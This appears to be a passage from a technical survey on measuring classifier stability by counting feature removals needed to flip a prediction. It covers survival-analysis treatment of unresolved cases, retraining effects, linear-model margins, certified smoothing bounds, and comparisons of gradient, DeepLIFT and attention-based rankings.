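This choice alone could produce the difference between the sexes. Suppose that correctly classified samples of both sexes need 19 removals on average, and that misclassified samples count as zero. If the network correctly classifies 84% of females and 72% of males, the averages are 16.0 and 13.7, almost exactly the published figures. In a collection that is 42% female, these rates also give an overall accuracy of 77%. So the published averages could arise even if correct predictions were equally stable for both sexes.

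The class sizes are uncertain because the 2020 article gives 42% males and 58% females, while the random forest paper gives the reverse for what appear to be the same 1,591 samples. The lower count for males fits the idea that small classes are less stable if males are the smaller group, but contradicts it if females are.

It's also unclear what the network uses to predict sex. A version trained only on contaminants was about 76% accurate, almost as good as the full network. Fiosina and colleagues noticed that many of the microRNAs important to their random forests were linked to cancer, which is more common in men. They concluded that the classifier sometimes relied on disease and sometimes on real differences between the sexes. If the neural network does the same, some of the 15.9 RNAs may be signs of cancer.

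Fiosina and colleagues report no spread around their averages and no counts for random removal or another ranking method. Without these, a reader can't tell whether 15.9 and 13.7 differ by more than chance, or whether a better ranking would have reduced both to five.

### Averages and unresolved cases

Two classes can have the same average count but differ greatly in stability. Counts of 13, 14, 14, 14 and 15 have the same average as counts of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 60, but the medians are 14 and 3. Most samples in the second class are fragile, and the single count of 60 makes up most of the average. A stability table should therefore give the median and the range of the middle half of the counts.

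Dropping unresolved cases removes the most stable samples, while recording the limit as their count treats them as if they had changed class at that point. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive, because they know only that these patients survived at least until then. Survival analysis uses this partial information, and it works equally well for removal counts.

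Suppose five samples are tested with a limit of 50 removals. Three change class, after 4, 12 and 20 removals. A server failure stops the fourth sample's run after 9 removals, and the fifth reaches the limit unchanged. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard tool of survival analysis, estimates the share of samples that keep their class after each number of removals. At each class change, it multiplies the previous share by the fraction of samples still being tested that did not change.

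| Removals | Samples still under test | Share that keep their class |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |

The interrupted sample is included in the five at the first change but not in the three at the second. The median is 20, the first count at which the share falls to half or less. Dropping the two unresolved samples would make both the median and the average 12. Entering 9 and 50 as their counts would also give a median of 12, but the average would be 19.

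If a table needs averages, the analyst can add up the shares over the first 50 removals:

4 × 1 + 8 × 0.80 + 8 × 0.53 + 30 × 0.27 ≈ 22.7

This estimates the average count when every count above 50 is replaced by 50. The averages are comparable only if every class in the table uses the same limit.

The method assumes that the reason for stopping early is unrelated to the sample's stability. This is true of a server failure, but not of stopping because no features with positive scores remain, since such a sample is probably harder to change than the others.

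Some samples never change class, even with every feature removed. They should stay in the calculation as unresolved, and the table should show their share. The median can still be calculated if they make up less than half of the class. *adverSCarial* (Fievet, Broséus and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers that label single cells by type. In all five, altering every gene in every cell left the label unchanged for some cell types and some kinds of change.

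For the similarity table, a gland sample's prediction may change to blood on the way to brain. The analyst should continue past blood until the prediction is brain or the run reaches its limit. For the stability table, it helps to record each sample's new class as well as the count. This would show where predictions drift, for example if 70% of gland samples change to epithelium.

Confidence intervals must account for similarities between samples from the same dataset. The 2,215 tissue samples come from just 105 datasets. The tissue network was about 98% accurate on random test samples but only 83% accurate on datasets it had never seen, so samples from the same experiment share traits. An analyst can draw whole datasets at random, with replacement, and recalculate the median each time. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the medians form an approximate confidence interval. A class with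 only one dataset can't have a meaningful interval.

### Random and reverse order

The analyst should run the random-order check separately for each class, with perhaps 20 orders per sample. Suppose two classes both have a median of 15 features zeroed in ranked order before the prediction changes, but in random order one class takes 900 and the other takes 25. The ranking clearly identifies important features in the first class. In the second, zeroing almost any small set of features changes the prediction, so the count of 15 shows little about which RNAs matter.

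Removing features in reverse order starts with those that have the lowest class-difference scores. According to those scores, the first removals should strengthen the prediction. If the class changes early, either the scores are wrong for that sample or the zeros themselves disturb the network. If the class holds through many removals, the number of features left at the end shows how few are enough to keep the prediction.

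In the tumour data of Bontonou and colleagues, reverse removal left the logistic regression's predictions intact until only about 49 genes remained. Those genes were sufficient but not necessary, since the predictions were disturbed only when the top 817 genes were removed. In a related test with 100 trials, about 800 randomly chosen genes were enough for good accuracy, even without the genes ranked as important. Because so much of the information is repeated across genes, a high removal count doesn't mean that the top genes are irreplaceable.

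In *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling by statistical and machine learning*, the same group (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2024) later ran both orders on five cancer classification tasks. They state that they averaged only over correctly classified samples, which avoids the uncertainty in the small-RNA counts. When telling breast tumours from healthy tissue, a logistic regression trained to use few genes needed about 70 of them to keep its predictions, while a neural network needed about 1,400, though both were more than 99% accurate. A stability table therefore describes a particular classifier, since two with similar accuracy can give very different tables for the same tissues.

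Fievet and colleagues found that the kind of change matters just as much. They counted how many genes an algorithm had to alter before the classifier gave a group of cells a new label. The algorithm could raise or lower each gene's value by an amount the researchers set.

| Cell group | Genes altered, small changes | Genes altered, large changes |
|---|---|---|
| CD8 T cells | 151 | 3 |
| Smooth muscle cells | 2,121 | 43 |
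| Mesenchymal cells | 1,109 | 55 |
| Macrophages | 1,806 | 65 |

All four rows use the same type of neural network, trained separately on four datasets. Smooth muscle cells seem the most stable with small changes but the third most stable with large ones, so even the ranking of classes by stability can depend on how the analyst alters the genes.

Fievet and colleagues tested another classifier on blood cells, looking for single genes that could change a label. Switching a gene off, by setting it to nearly its lowest value, worked for an average of one gene per cell type, while switching a gene on, by setting it to nearly its highest value, worked for about 12. A table based only on zeroing would miss most of these weaknesses.

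### Repeating the analysis on retrained networks

Retraining a network from a different random starting point produces slightly different weights, which may change the removal counts. The changes can be large because a removal run stops as soon as the class changes, leaving the altered sample close to the boundary between two classes. A small shift of that boundary can then reverse the result.

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured how often counterfactuals that let features take new values fail on retrained networks. For each of six datasets, they trained one network and searched for small changes to each input that altered the network's prediction. They then trained 100 more networks with different random starting points, and another 100 with one training example removed. On German credit data, 56% of the counterfactuals from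 one common method failed on the networks with new starting points, and 41% failed on those with an example removed. The highest failure rate was 94%, on data about epileptic seizures.

Larger changes to the input weren't reliably safer. The distance between the original input and the counterfactual explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates, and about 5% or less on five of the six datasets. Black and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the boundaries. Moving further past a linear model's single straight boundary is always safer, but a deep network's boundary bends, so moving away from one part of it can bring the input closer to another. Moving the counterfactual to a nearby point where the network was more confident and its output changed less steeply cut the 56% failure rate to 7%.

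*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) extends the comparison to eight kinds of model change. Networks trained from a new starting point disagreed with the original on only 4.57% of ordinary test inputs, averaged over four datasets. Yet on breast cancer data, half of the counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues failed on such networks, compared with only 4% after small random changes to the original network's weights. High agreement on real inputs can therefore coexist with disagreement on altered ones.

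Retraining a network raises two questions about removal counts. The first is whether zeroing the same RNAs still changes the prediction. The second is whether the count stays similar when the analyst ranks the retrained network's features again. The count can stay similar even if zeroing the original RNAs no longer changes the prediction, because a different set of about 16 RNAs may work for each network. The class averages would then be reproducible even though the lists of RNAs were not. Bontonou and colleagues trained each of their neural networks ten times and found that the top-ranked genes varied between runs, so the analyst must rank the features again for each retrained network.

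Kostrzewa and Zięba's reporting format suits a stability table well. They calculated each result separately for five independently trained networks and reported the mean and standard deviation. Even thousands of tests on one network can't replace testing a second, because they all reflect the first network's peculiarities. They also reported the share of inputs for which a method found no counterfactual, instead of leaving those inputs out of the average without saying so.

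To compare two classes, the analyst should calculate the difference between their medians within each network, then check how that difference varies across networks. If females need more removals than males in each of ten retrained networks, the difference is unlikely to be an accident of training. If the direction of the difference varies between networks, a gap such as 15.9 versus 13.7 reflects the particular network more than the classes.

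## Reading the count as a margin

The removal count can be read as a margin, a measure of how far an input is from getting a different prediction. A prediction that stays the same after many removals seems more secure than one that changes after two. For a linear model, a short formula relates the count to the logit gap. The count also depends on how the evidence is spread over the features, so an input with a large gap can have a small count.

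### The formula for a linear model

Let g be the logit gap between the predicted class and one rival, and let d(j) be the class-difference score of feature j. In a linear model, removing feature j lowers the gap by exactly d(j), whatever else is missing. The gap is therefore

g = b + d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)

where the bias b is the gap that remains when every feature is missing. As the proof for best-first search showed, removing the features with the largest d(j) first gives the smallest count, so

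minimum removal count = the smallest m for which the m largest d(j) add up to more than g

If the positive d(j) sum to no more than g, no removal can change the prediction to this rival. Substituting the formula for g shows that a flip is possible only if the negative d(j), ignoring their sign, add up to more than b. This is always true when b is negative, but when b is positive it requires the input to contain enough evidence for the rival. Suppose b is 0.5 and the input has a single feature with d = 0.1. The gap is 0.6, and removing the feature still leaves 0.5, so the prediction can't change.

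Now take one text classifier with a bias of −1 and three texts:

| Text | Contributions of its words | Gap | Probability of the class | Minimum count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.5 and 0.4 | 2.9 | 95% | 2 |
| B | thirteen of 0.3 | 2.9 | 95% | 10 |
| C | thirteen of 0.15 | 0.95 | 72% | 7 |

In text A, the largest contribution is too small to close the gap on its own, but the top two add up to 3.5, which is enough. In text B, the top nine words add up to only 2.7, so it takes ten, which add up to 3.0. B therefore needs five times as many removals as A, even though the two texts have the same gap and the same probability. Text C also needs more removals than A, although its gap is only a third of A's.

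Text C could be text B with every word half as frequent. So among texts with the same pattern of evidence, the count falls as the gap narrows, but not in proportion. Here the gap falls by two thirds and the count by less than one third.

The formula also gives quick limits on the count. The count is more than g divided by the largest d(j). If a flip is possible, the count is at most one more than g divided by the average positive d(j). For text A these limits are 1.45 and 3.2, so the count is 2 or 3.

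In a network with hidden layers, the formula gives a prediction that the analyst can test. The three-input network used to illustrate saturation has a gap of 0.6 above its threshold. DeepLIFT's scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 correctly predict a count of 2. Gradient times input gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, which wrongly predict that the class can never change. If the predicted and observed counts differ a lot, the scores are a poor guide to how zeroing inputs affects the prediction for that example.

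### Scores and counts on real web pages

Martens and Provost's linear model of adult web pages shows the same pattern, and its counts are exact minimums. The model labels a page as adult if its score is above zero.

| Score | Distinct words on the page | Words removed | Average fall in score per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.229 | 61 | 7 | 0.033 |
| 0.803 | 51 | 8 | 0.102 |
| 0.811 | 106 | 24 | 0.034 |
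| 0.895 | 89 | 4 | 0.226 |
| 1.048 | 36 | 6 | 0.176 |
| 1.501 | 180 | 35 | 0.043 |

The page with a score of 0.229 needed 7 removals, while a page with almost four times that score needed 4. Each word removed from the second page supported the adult class about seven times as strongly as each word removed from the first. Two pages with nearly equal scores, 0.803 and 0.811, needed 8 and 24 removals.

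Martens and Provost also plot how the score falls as they remove words from three other pages. The page with the highest starting score changed class after about 15 removals, while the page mentioned earlier that needed 40 had a lower starting score. They conclude that the model flags some pages because of a few strong words and others because of many weak ones.

### Wrongly and rightly flagged pages

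If the count works as a margin, wrong predictions should tend to have lower counts than right ones. Martens and Provost compared the two groups for the linear model, with a limit of 30 words:

| Pages labelled adult by the model | Explained within 30 words | Average words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly | 90.3% | 9.2 |
| Rightly | 76.0% | 15.3 |

The averages leave out the pages beyond the limit, which are 9.7% of the wrongly flagged pages and 24.0% of the rightly flagged ones, so they omit more high counts from the second group. If each rightly flagged page beyond the limit needed just 31 words, the fewest possible, that group's average would rise to 19.1. The wrongly flagged pages would match that average only if those beyond the limit needed about 111 words each. The limit therefore can't plausibly explain the difference, and probably makes it look smaller than it is.

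The comparison rests on roughly 40 errors. The test set had about 2,570 pages, half of them without adult content, and the model wrongly flagged 3% of that half. Martens and Provost examined the removed words and concluded that the human labels were probably wrong for several of these pages, including the two in the earlier table that needed 24 and 35 removals. Three pages that the model did misclassify needed only 7, 8 and 2. The model stopped classifying the last of these as adult when the words "searches" and "airline" were removed. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that correcting the labels would widen the difference.

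A low count is still weak evidence of an error in any single case. The page that needed only four removals was correctly flagged.

### Three other margins

The logit gap is the simplest alternative to the count, and it takes one run of the classifier. Another is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Yousefzadeh (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, calls any input that gives two classes equal scores a flip point. The closest one solves this problem:

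minimise the distance between x and x′, with the probability of each class at x′ equal to ½

In a linear model, the distance is the gap divided by a constant:

distance = g / √(sum of the squared weight differences)

The weight differences are the predicted class's weights minus the rival's. For two classes, ranking all inputs by the gap therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the distance.

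Another margin is the smallest number of features that must change to change the prediction, when each may take any permitted value. Barceló and colleagues proved that this number is hard to compute for networks with hidden layers, and showed that it is quick to compute for decision trees.

To compare the measures, suppose each word in texts A and B has a value of 1 and each word in text C has a value of 0.5. Suppose also that the classifier's vocabulary contains one more word, which appears in none of the three texts and has a weight of −3 and a maximum value of 1.

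| Text | Gap | Distance to the boundary | Fewest features changed | Minimum removal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.71 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1 | 7 |

Adding the new word to any of the texts changes the class at once, so the fewest features changed is 1 in every row. The word also shortens the distances, which would otherwise be 1.05, 1.05 and 0.35. It has no effect on the removal counts, because an analyst can't remove a word that isn't there. (The distances here allow negative word frequencies. Without them, they are 0.74, 0.91 and 0.30.)

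Yousefzadeh gives a real case in which the nearest flip point doesn't change the fewest features. A network used 20 features to classify credit applicants as good or bad risks. For one applicant rated a bad risk, no change to a single feature could flip the decision, but changing two features could, for 29 of the 190 possible pairs. The nearest flip point, however, changed five features by moderate amounts, because minimising distance favours several small changes over two large ones.

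The count also depends on the range of permitted values. Another network predicted that a client would miss a payment. Changing only the current bill reversed the prediction, but the bill had to go from $3,913 to −$2,310,000. Ruling out such values would raise the number of features that must change for many inputs.

In the credit-risk data, misclassified applicants were relatively close to their flip points, while correctly classified ones could be close or far. The counts for the web pages show a similar pattern. By either measure, a small margin is a reason to check a prediction, and a large one is mild evidence that it is right.

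### Which measure bounds which

| What the analyst knows | What follows for the minimum removal count |
|---|---|
| Removing some set of m features changes the class | At most m |
| At least k features must change, whatever values they take | At least k |
| The boundary is at least D away, and removal changes each feature by at most c | At least (D/c)² |
| The gap is g, and no single removal ever lowers it by more than L | More than g/L |

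The second row requires the removal value to be one that the features may take. The third row holds because removing m features moves the input a Euclidean distance of at most c·√m, and the input must cross the boundary to change class. For gene expression scaled from 0 to 1, an input at distance 3 from the boundary needs at least nine removals to change class.

The third row requires a proven lower bound on the distance to the boundary, but a flip point found by search gives only an upper bound. Yousefzadeh searches for the closest flip point with standard optimisation software, which can stop at a point that is only the closest in its neighbourhood. Several programs almost always agreed on the same point, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that no closer one exists.

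Each of these measures sets an upper limit on the count only if it comes with a removal set. An input can lie almost on the boundary even when no removal changes its class, as in the example with a gap of 0.6 and a bias of 0.5.

Changes of scale also affect the measures differently. Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies the gap by 10 but doesn't change the distance or the counts. Recording a feature in months instead of years changes the distance but not the gap or the counts, if the analyst retrains or rescales the weights to match. Cutting an image into smaller patches changes both counts but not the gap or the distance.

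*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) studies networks with random weights and two-valued inputs, a special case in which the gap closely tracks the number of inputs that must be switched to change the class. That number rises linearly with the size of the output score. The paper gives a rough argument that a network with n inputs and a typical score needs at least about √(n / (8 ln n)) switches, or six for 2,500 inputs. No input in such a network is much more important than the others, so differences in how the evidence is spread hardly matter. Training weakens the link by making some features far more important than others, and the web pages show how large this effect can be.

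### What a guarantee requires

A removal run gives only an upper bound, the first row of the table. To guarantee that a class is stable, the analyst needs a lower bound, which requires knowing how much any removal could change the output.

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, get such a limit by altering the classifier. Their "smoothed" classifier makes many masked copies of the input, keeping each feature with probability λ and setting it to zero otherwise. It runs the original classifier on each copy and outputs the average class probabilities.

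Removing one feature affects only the masks that would have kept it, which are a share λ of the total. In each of those, a class's probability can change by at most 1, so the average changes by at most λ. Each removal can therefore lower the leading class by λ and raise the runner-up by λ, which gives

guaranteed number of removals = (probability of the top class − probability of the runner-up) / (2λ)

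rounded down. With λ = 1/8 and smoothed probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05, the result is 3.2. No set of three features can change the class, so the minimum removal count is at least 4.

The guaranteed number can't exceed 1/(2λ), because two probabilities differ by at most 1. This limit is only 2 for λ = 1/4 and 4 for λ = 1/8. To reach 4, the original classifier must receive only an eighth of the features on average. Accuracy falls as λ falls, and in the experiments it fell most for a ResNet-50.

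Xue and colleagues divided photographs into 64 patches, so a guarantee of two removals covers about 3% of an image. When they searched for changes that would alter the class, they often had to change as much as half the image. They take this to mean that the guarantee is very cautious. But part of the difference may arise because their definition of stability leaves the highest-ranked patches in place, while the mathematical guarantee covers the removal of any patches, including the most important.

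The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a hospital uses the original network, the guarantee does not cover the predictions its staff see.

Other smoothing methods add random noise to the feature values. *Certified Circuits* (2026) states the general result that, with a chosen level of confidence, the prediction is the same for every input within some distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that the result is only probable because the average over the noise has no formula, so the analyst has to estimate it from samples. Xue and colleagues avoid sampling error by choosing masks that depend on each other, so that 64 runs give the exact average. A guaranteed distance can still give a minimum number of removals. If features run from 0 to 1, the third row of the table shows that a distance of 1.5 means at least three removals are needed to change the prediction.

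For text, *AdaptDel* (2025) smooths a classifier by randomly deleting tokens at a rate that depends on the input, and guarantees that the predicted class stays the same for all edits up to a certain number. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) instead guarantees that if an attacker changes the class by modifying at most T features, its explanation will report at least a certain number of those features as important.

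*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a prediction stays the same under random changes, instead of requiring every possible change to be harmless. The test starts from an image that shows only the patches an explanation selects, then adds up to r more at random. In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead turtle from the selected patches but predicted "coral reef" after three more were added. The method works on the original classifier, and 150 samples are enough to estimate the share of harmless additions to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence.

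Sampling random additions doesn't give a lower bound on the removal count. If 299 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, the analyst can be 95% confident that at most 1% of such additions would change it. But Jin and colleagues use images of 196 patches with 49 selected, which leaves about 530,000 ways to add up to three patches, and 1% of those is about 5,300. The method also adds patches to a partial image, while a removal test starts from a complete one. An analyst could sample random removals in the same way, which would put error limits on the usual random-order baseline. This would still miss a rare set of patches whose removal changes the prediction, and a good ranking is designed to find such sets.

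Logical methods can prove a lower bound on the count for the original network if that network is small enough. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes explanations that list features whose current values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. The classifier's confidence may still vary widely. *FAME* (2026) computes similar sets of features for neural networks but lets the other features vary only within a chosen range, so its guarantee covers removal only if that range includes the value used to remove a feature.

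If the values of a set of features guarantee the class on their own, any removal that changes the class must include at least one feature from that set. If there are four such sets, no two of which share a feature, the minimum removal count is at least 4. In the three-input network, with inputs between 0 and 1, x1 = 1 alone guarantees class 1, and so does x2 = 1, so at least two removals are necessary. Removing x1 and x2 changes the class, so the minimum is exactly 2.

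### Counting training examples

A prediction also depends on the examples the classifier learned from. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal before training would have changed a given prediction. They study two-class text tasks such as judging film reviews and grading essays.

Retraining the model without each possible set of training examples would take far too long, so the basic method estimates how much the predicted probability would change if each example were removed. It sorts the examples by this estimate and adds up the changes until the total is enough to cross the decision threshold. The calculation has the same form as the one for a linear model, with training examples in place of features. A refined version updates the model and repeats the estimate within the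 set it has found. For film reviews represented by word counts, this cut the average set from 247 examples to 151.

Yang and colleagues then retrained the models to check the results. For the film reviews, the method found a set for 78% of test texts, and retraining confirmed essentially all of them. For tweets represented by the outputs of the language model BERT, it found a set for 90%, but retraining changed the prediction for only 68%. For essays represented by word counts, it found a set for just 12%.

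The number of examples tended to be larger when the predicted probability was farther from 50%, but in many cases a small set was enough to reverse a confident prediction. The count therefore adds information to the probability, just as a removal count adds information to the logit gap, because a confident prediction may depend on a few influential items. In one case the model misclassified a film review as negative, and removing a single training review would have corrected the error. Both reviews mentioned sex and drugs but otherwise had little in common.

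All of these results come from logistic regression, a linear model. Yang and colleagues say that a small set seems to indicate a fragile prediction but that they have not tested this.

Neither the removal count nor the training count bounds the other. A model may classify a review as positive because of the single word "superb", in which case the removal count is 1. But if thousands of training reviews taught the model that "superb" is positive, removing a few of them would not change the prediction. The removal count measures how much the prediction depends on this input's features, and the training count measures how much it depends on the data the developers happened to collect.

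### When counts can be compared

An analyst can compare the counts of two inputs to the same classifier if the features, removal value, ranking method and stopping rule are also the same. The prediction with the higher count isn't necessarily more probable. When inputs differ in length, the share of features removed is also worth reporting. For example, two of the web pages needed 6 and 35 removals, but these were 17% and 19% of their words.

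For a network, each count is only an upper bound on the minimum, so one input is certain to have a higher minimum count than another only if a lower bound for the first exceeds the upper bound for the second.

Counts for two classes are comparable only if the classifier gives them similar scores when every feature is missing. The bias is the difference between those scores, and it changes sign when the classes swap places. In the text classifier above, the predicted class has a bias of −1 relative to its rival, so the rival has a bias of +1 relative to it. Text B has thirteen contributions of 0.3, and its prediction changes after ten removals. A text with thirteen contributions of 0.3 in favour of the rival has equally strong and equally spread evidence, but its gap starts at 4.9 and cannot fall below 1, so its prediction never changes.

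Counts have an advantage over gaps for comparing two models because they don't depend on the scale of the logits. Both models must use the same features and removal value, and the analyst should include only inputs that both assign to the same class. An upper bound on a nonlinear model's count can show that it needs fewer removals than a linear model, as it did for the web pages, but not that it needs more. If the nonlinear model had averaged 20 words instead of 11.1, a better search might have brought the average below the linear model's 15.1.

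## How gradient, DeepLIFT and search-based rankings compare

An analyst can compare rankings by counting how many inputs must be removed in each order before the predicted class changes, keeping the classifier, inputs, removal value and stopping rule the same. The best ranking needs the fewest removals. No method is best on every kind of network. On some small text classifiers, gradients do as well as methods that need far more computation, but on BERT they do little better than a random order. The best-known result in DeepLIFT's favor depends on which of its rules the analyst uses.

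### Flip-based measures and the pixel-flipping curve

Long inputs often need more removals than short ones, so comparisons on text usually divide the count by the length of the input:

fraction to a flip = removal count / number of features in the input

If the class of a 20-word review changes after 5 removals, the fraction removed is 0.25. A lower fraction is better. A quicker measure is the share of texts whose class changes when only the top-ranked word is removed. A higher share is better.

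Pixel-flipping follows the classifier's score instead. The analyst plots the probability of the predicted class after 0, 1, 2 and more removals, and a good ranking makes this curve fall steeply. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, sums up the curve with a formula from Samek and colleagues:

area over the curve = 1/(K + 1) × sum over k from 1 to K of [f(x) − f(x without its top k features)]

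Here f is the probability of the predicted class and K is the number of removals. The analyst averages the area over all inputs, and a larger area is better. The area and the count can disagree about which of two rankings is better. In a two-class classifier, the prediction changes when f falls below 0.5.

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with ranking P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
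| Probability with ranking Q | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Ranking Q has a lower count than ranking P (3 against 4), but P has a larger area (0.30 against 0.23) because it lowers the probability early. Both rankings score the same on the top-feature measure, since neither changes the class with one removal. The area has the advantage of including inputs whose class never changes, but it requires probabilities, while a count requires only the predicted class.

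Whichever measure the analyst uses, both rankings should be tested on the same examples. For a neural classifier of film reviews, Nguyen found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the classifier's confidence and the fraction of inputs that had to be zeroed, in the order given by a gradient ranking, to change its prediction. A ranking tested on more confident predictions would therefore look worse than an equally good one tested on less confident predictions.

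### DeepLIFT on handwritten digits

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT in 2017 by erasing parts of one handwritten digit to make it look like another. They trained a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. For each of 1,000 test images of the original digit, they chose a target digit, such as 3 or 6 for an 8, and ranked the pixels by class-difference score. They erased the highest-scoring pixels first, stopping after 157 pixels (20% of the image) or when no positive scores remained. Then they measured how far the log-odds had shifted from the original digit to the target, which equals the fall in the logit gap.

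DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule shifted the log-odds most. Integrated gradients and gradient times input came next, with similar results. Integrated gradients did equally well with 5 points and with 10. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values in the backward pass, did poorly.

Integrated gradients was designed to cope with saturation, but it only tied with gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that saturation is uncommon in this digit classifier. DeepLIFT therefore probably led because RevealCancel separates positive and negative influences that cancel. Performance fell when the researchers put the Rescale rule in various layers instead, so this experiment isn't evidence that DeepLIFT with Rescale beats gradients.

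The experiment also doesn't measure how many pixels must be erased before the prediction changes. Suppose an image starts with a gap of 8, and after 157 erased pixels one ranking has lowered it by 20 and another by 15. Both have changed the prediction, but the ranking that lowered the gap by 15 may have done so with fewer erased pixels.

In a second test in the same paper, Shrikumar and colleagues inserted binding patterns for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, into artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. One of the network's tasks was to detect sequences containing both patterns. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less, while DeepLIFT with RevealCancel never did. In a removal test, such a score would put the pattern near the end of the removal order, even though destroying it alone should change a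 positive answer.

### Gradients against single removal

For text, Nguyen compared gradients with single removal and LIME on two tasks: telling newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Each task used a linear classifier and a neural network with 512 hidden units. LIME deletes random words from many copies of a text and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, so its scores improve with more copies.

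| Ranking | Posts, linear | Posts, network | Reviews, linear | Reviews, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86% | 89% | 66% | 68% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 44% | 53% | 17% | 20% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 19% | 26% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Single removal | 16% | 27% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Gradient | – | 22% | – | 6.4% |

The figures are the average share of words deleted before the class changed. For the linear classifiers, single removal gives the best possible order, so the table shows how far LIME falls short of that order. With 500 copies, LIME needed almost three times as many deletions as necessary on the newsgroup posts.

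For the neural networks, the gradient did at least as well as single removal with much less computation. The two were practically equal on the film reviews. On the posts, the gradient needed fewer deletions, but the area over the curve for the first ten deletions was almost the same (0.1418 for the gradient and 0.1422 for single removal), so the gradient's advantage must come from words further down the ranking.

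The number of inputs that had to be zeroed depended as much on the task as on the ranking method. Nguyen suggests that a few strong words such as "terrific" can determine the sentiment of a review, while evidence about a post's topic is spread over more words.

### Attention weights as a ranking

Many text classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives each word a weight and passes on the weighted sum of the words' vectors. The weights add up to 1, and sorting them gives a ranking of the words. When Serrano and Smith erased the weights from the largest down, they usually had to remove a high fraction of the total before the decision changed, so the words with the most attention were often dispensable. They could remove less when the ranking used the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight.

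In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) repeated the comparison by deleting the words themselves. They used five datasets, two attention formulas and five encoders (the part of the network that turns words into vectors). The table gives the average fraction of words that had to be deleted to change the prediction when words are ranked by attention weight, by the weight's gradient, or by the product of the two.

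| Dataset | Average words | Attention | Gradient | Product | Texts flipped by the top word (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 24.1% |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 22 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 6.0% |
| News topics | 34 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 5.2% |
| Full film reviews | 185 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 10.3% |
| Hospital records | 2,180 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 4.3% |

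The order of the three rankings is the same in every row, with the product first and attention last. The fractions need text lengths beside them, because a small fraction of a long text can still be many words. Changing the hospital predictions takes the smallest fraction of the text, 0.10, but also the most words, about 220. For the film review sentences, 0.33 is about 7 words.

### Where gradients fail

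Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested three rankings that make no use of attention weights. Averaging their published figures over the five datasets, for one of the two attention formulas, gives these fractions to a flip:

| Encoder | Single removal | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional network | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
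| GRU | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| LSTM | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| BERT | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Single removal required zeroing about 40% of the words to change the prediction, regardless of the encoder. Gradient times input was the best of the three methods for the perceptron but the worst for BERT, where it required zeroing three quarters of the words.

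BERT mixes information between words much more than a perceptron does, so each word's vector also depends on the rest of the sentence. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in one word's input. Deleting the word also changes the vectors of all the others, so the gradient is probably a poor guide to that larger change.

In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) tested BERT and two similar models, using a random order of inputs for comparison. They took attention scores from each model's last layer.

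| Ranking | Film sentences | News topics | Clinical trial reports | Reading questions | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Attention | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

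With BERT, gradient times input was within 0.03 of a random order on three of the five datasets. Plain attention was the best or joint best ranking on four. In the earlier experiments with recurrent networks, it had been the weakest of the three attention-based rankings, so those results were a poor guide to choosing a ranking for BERT.

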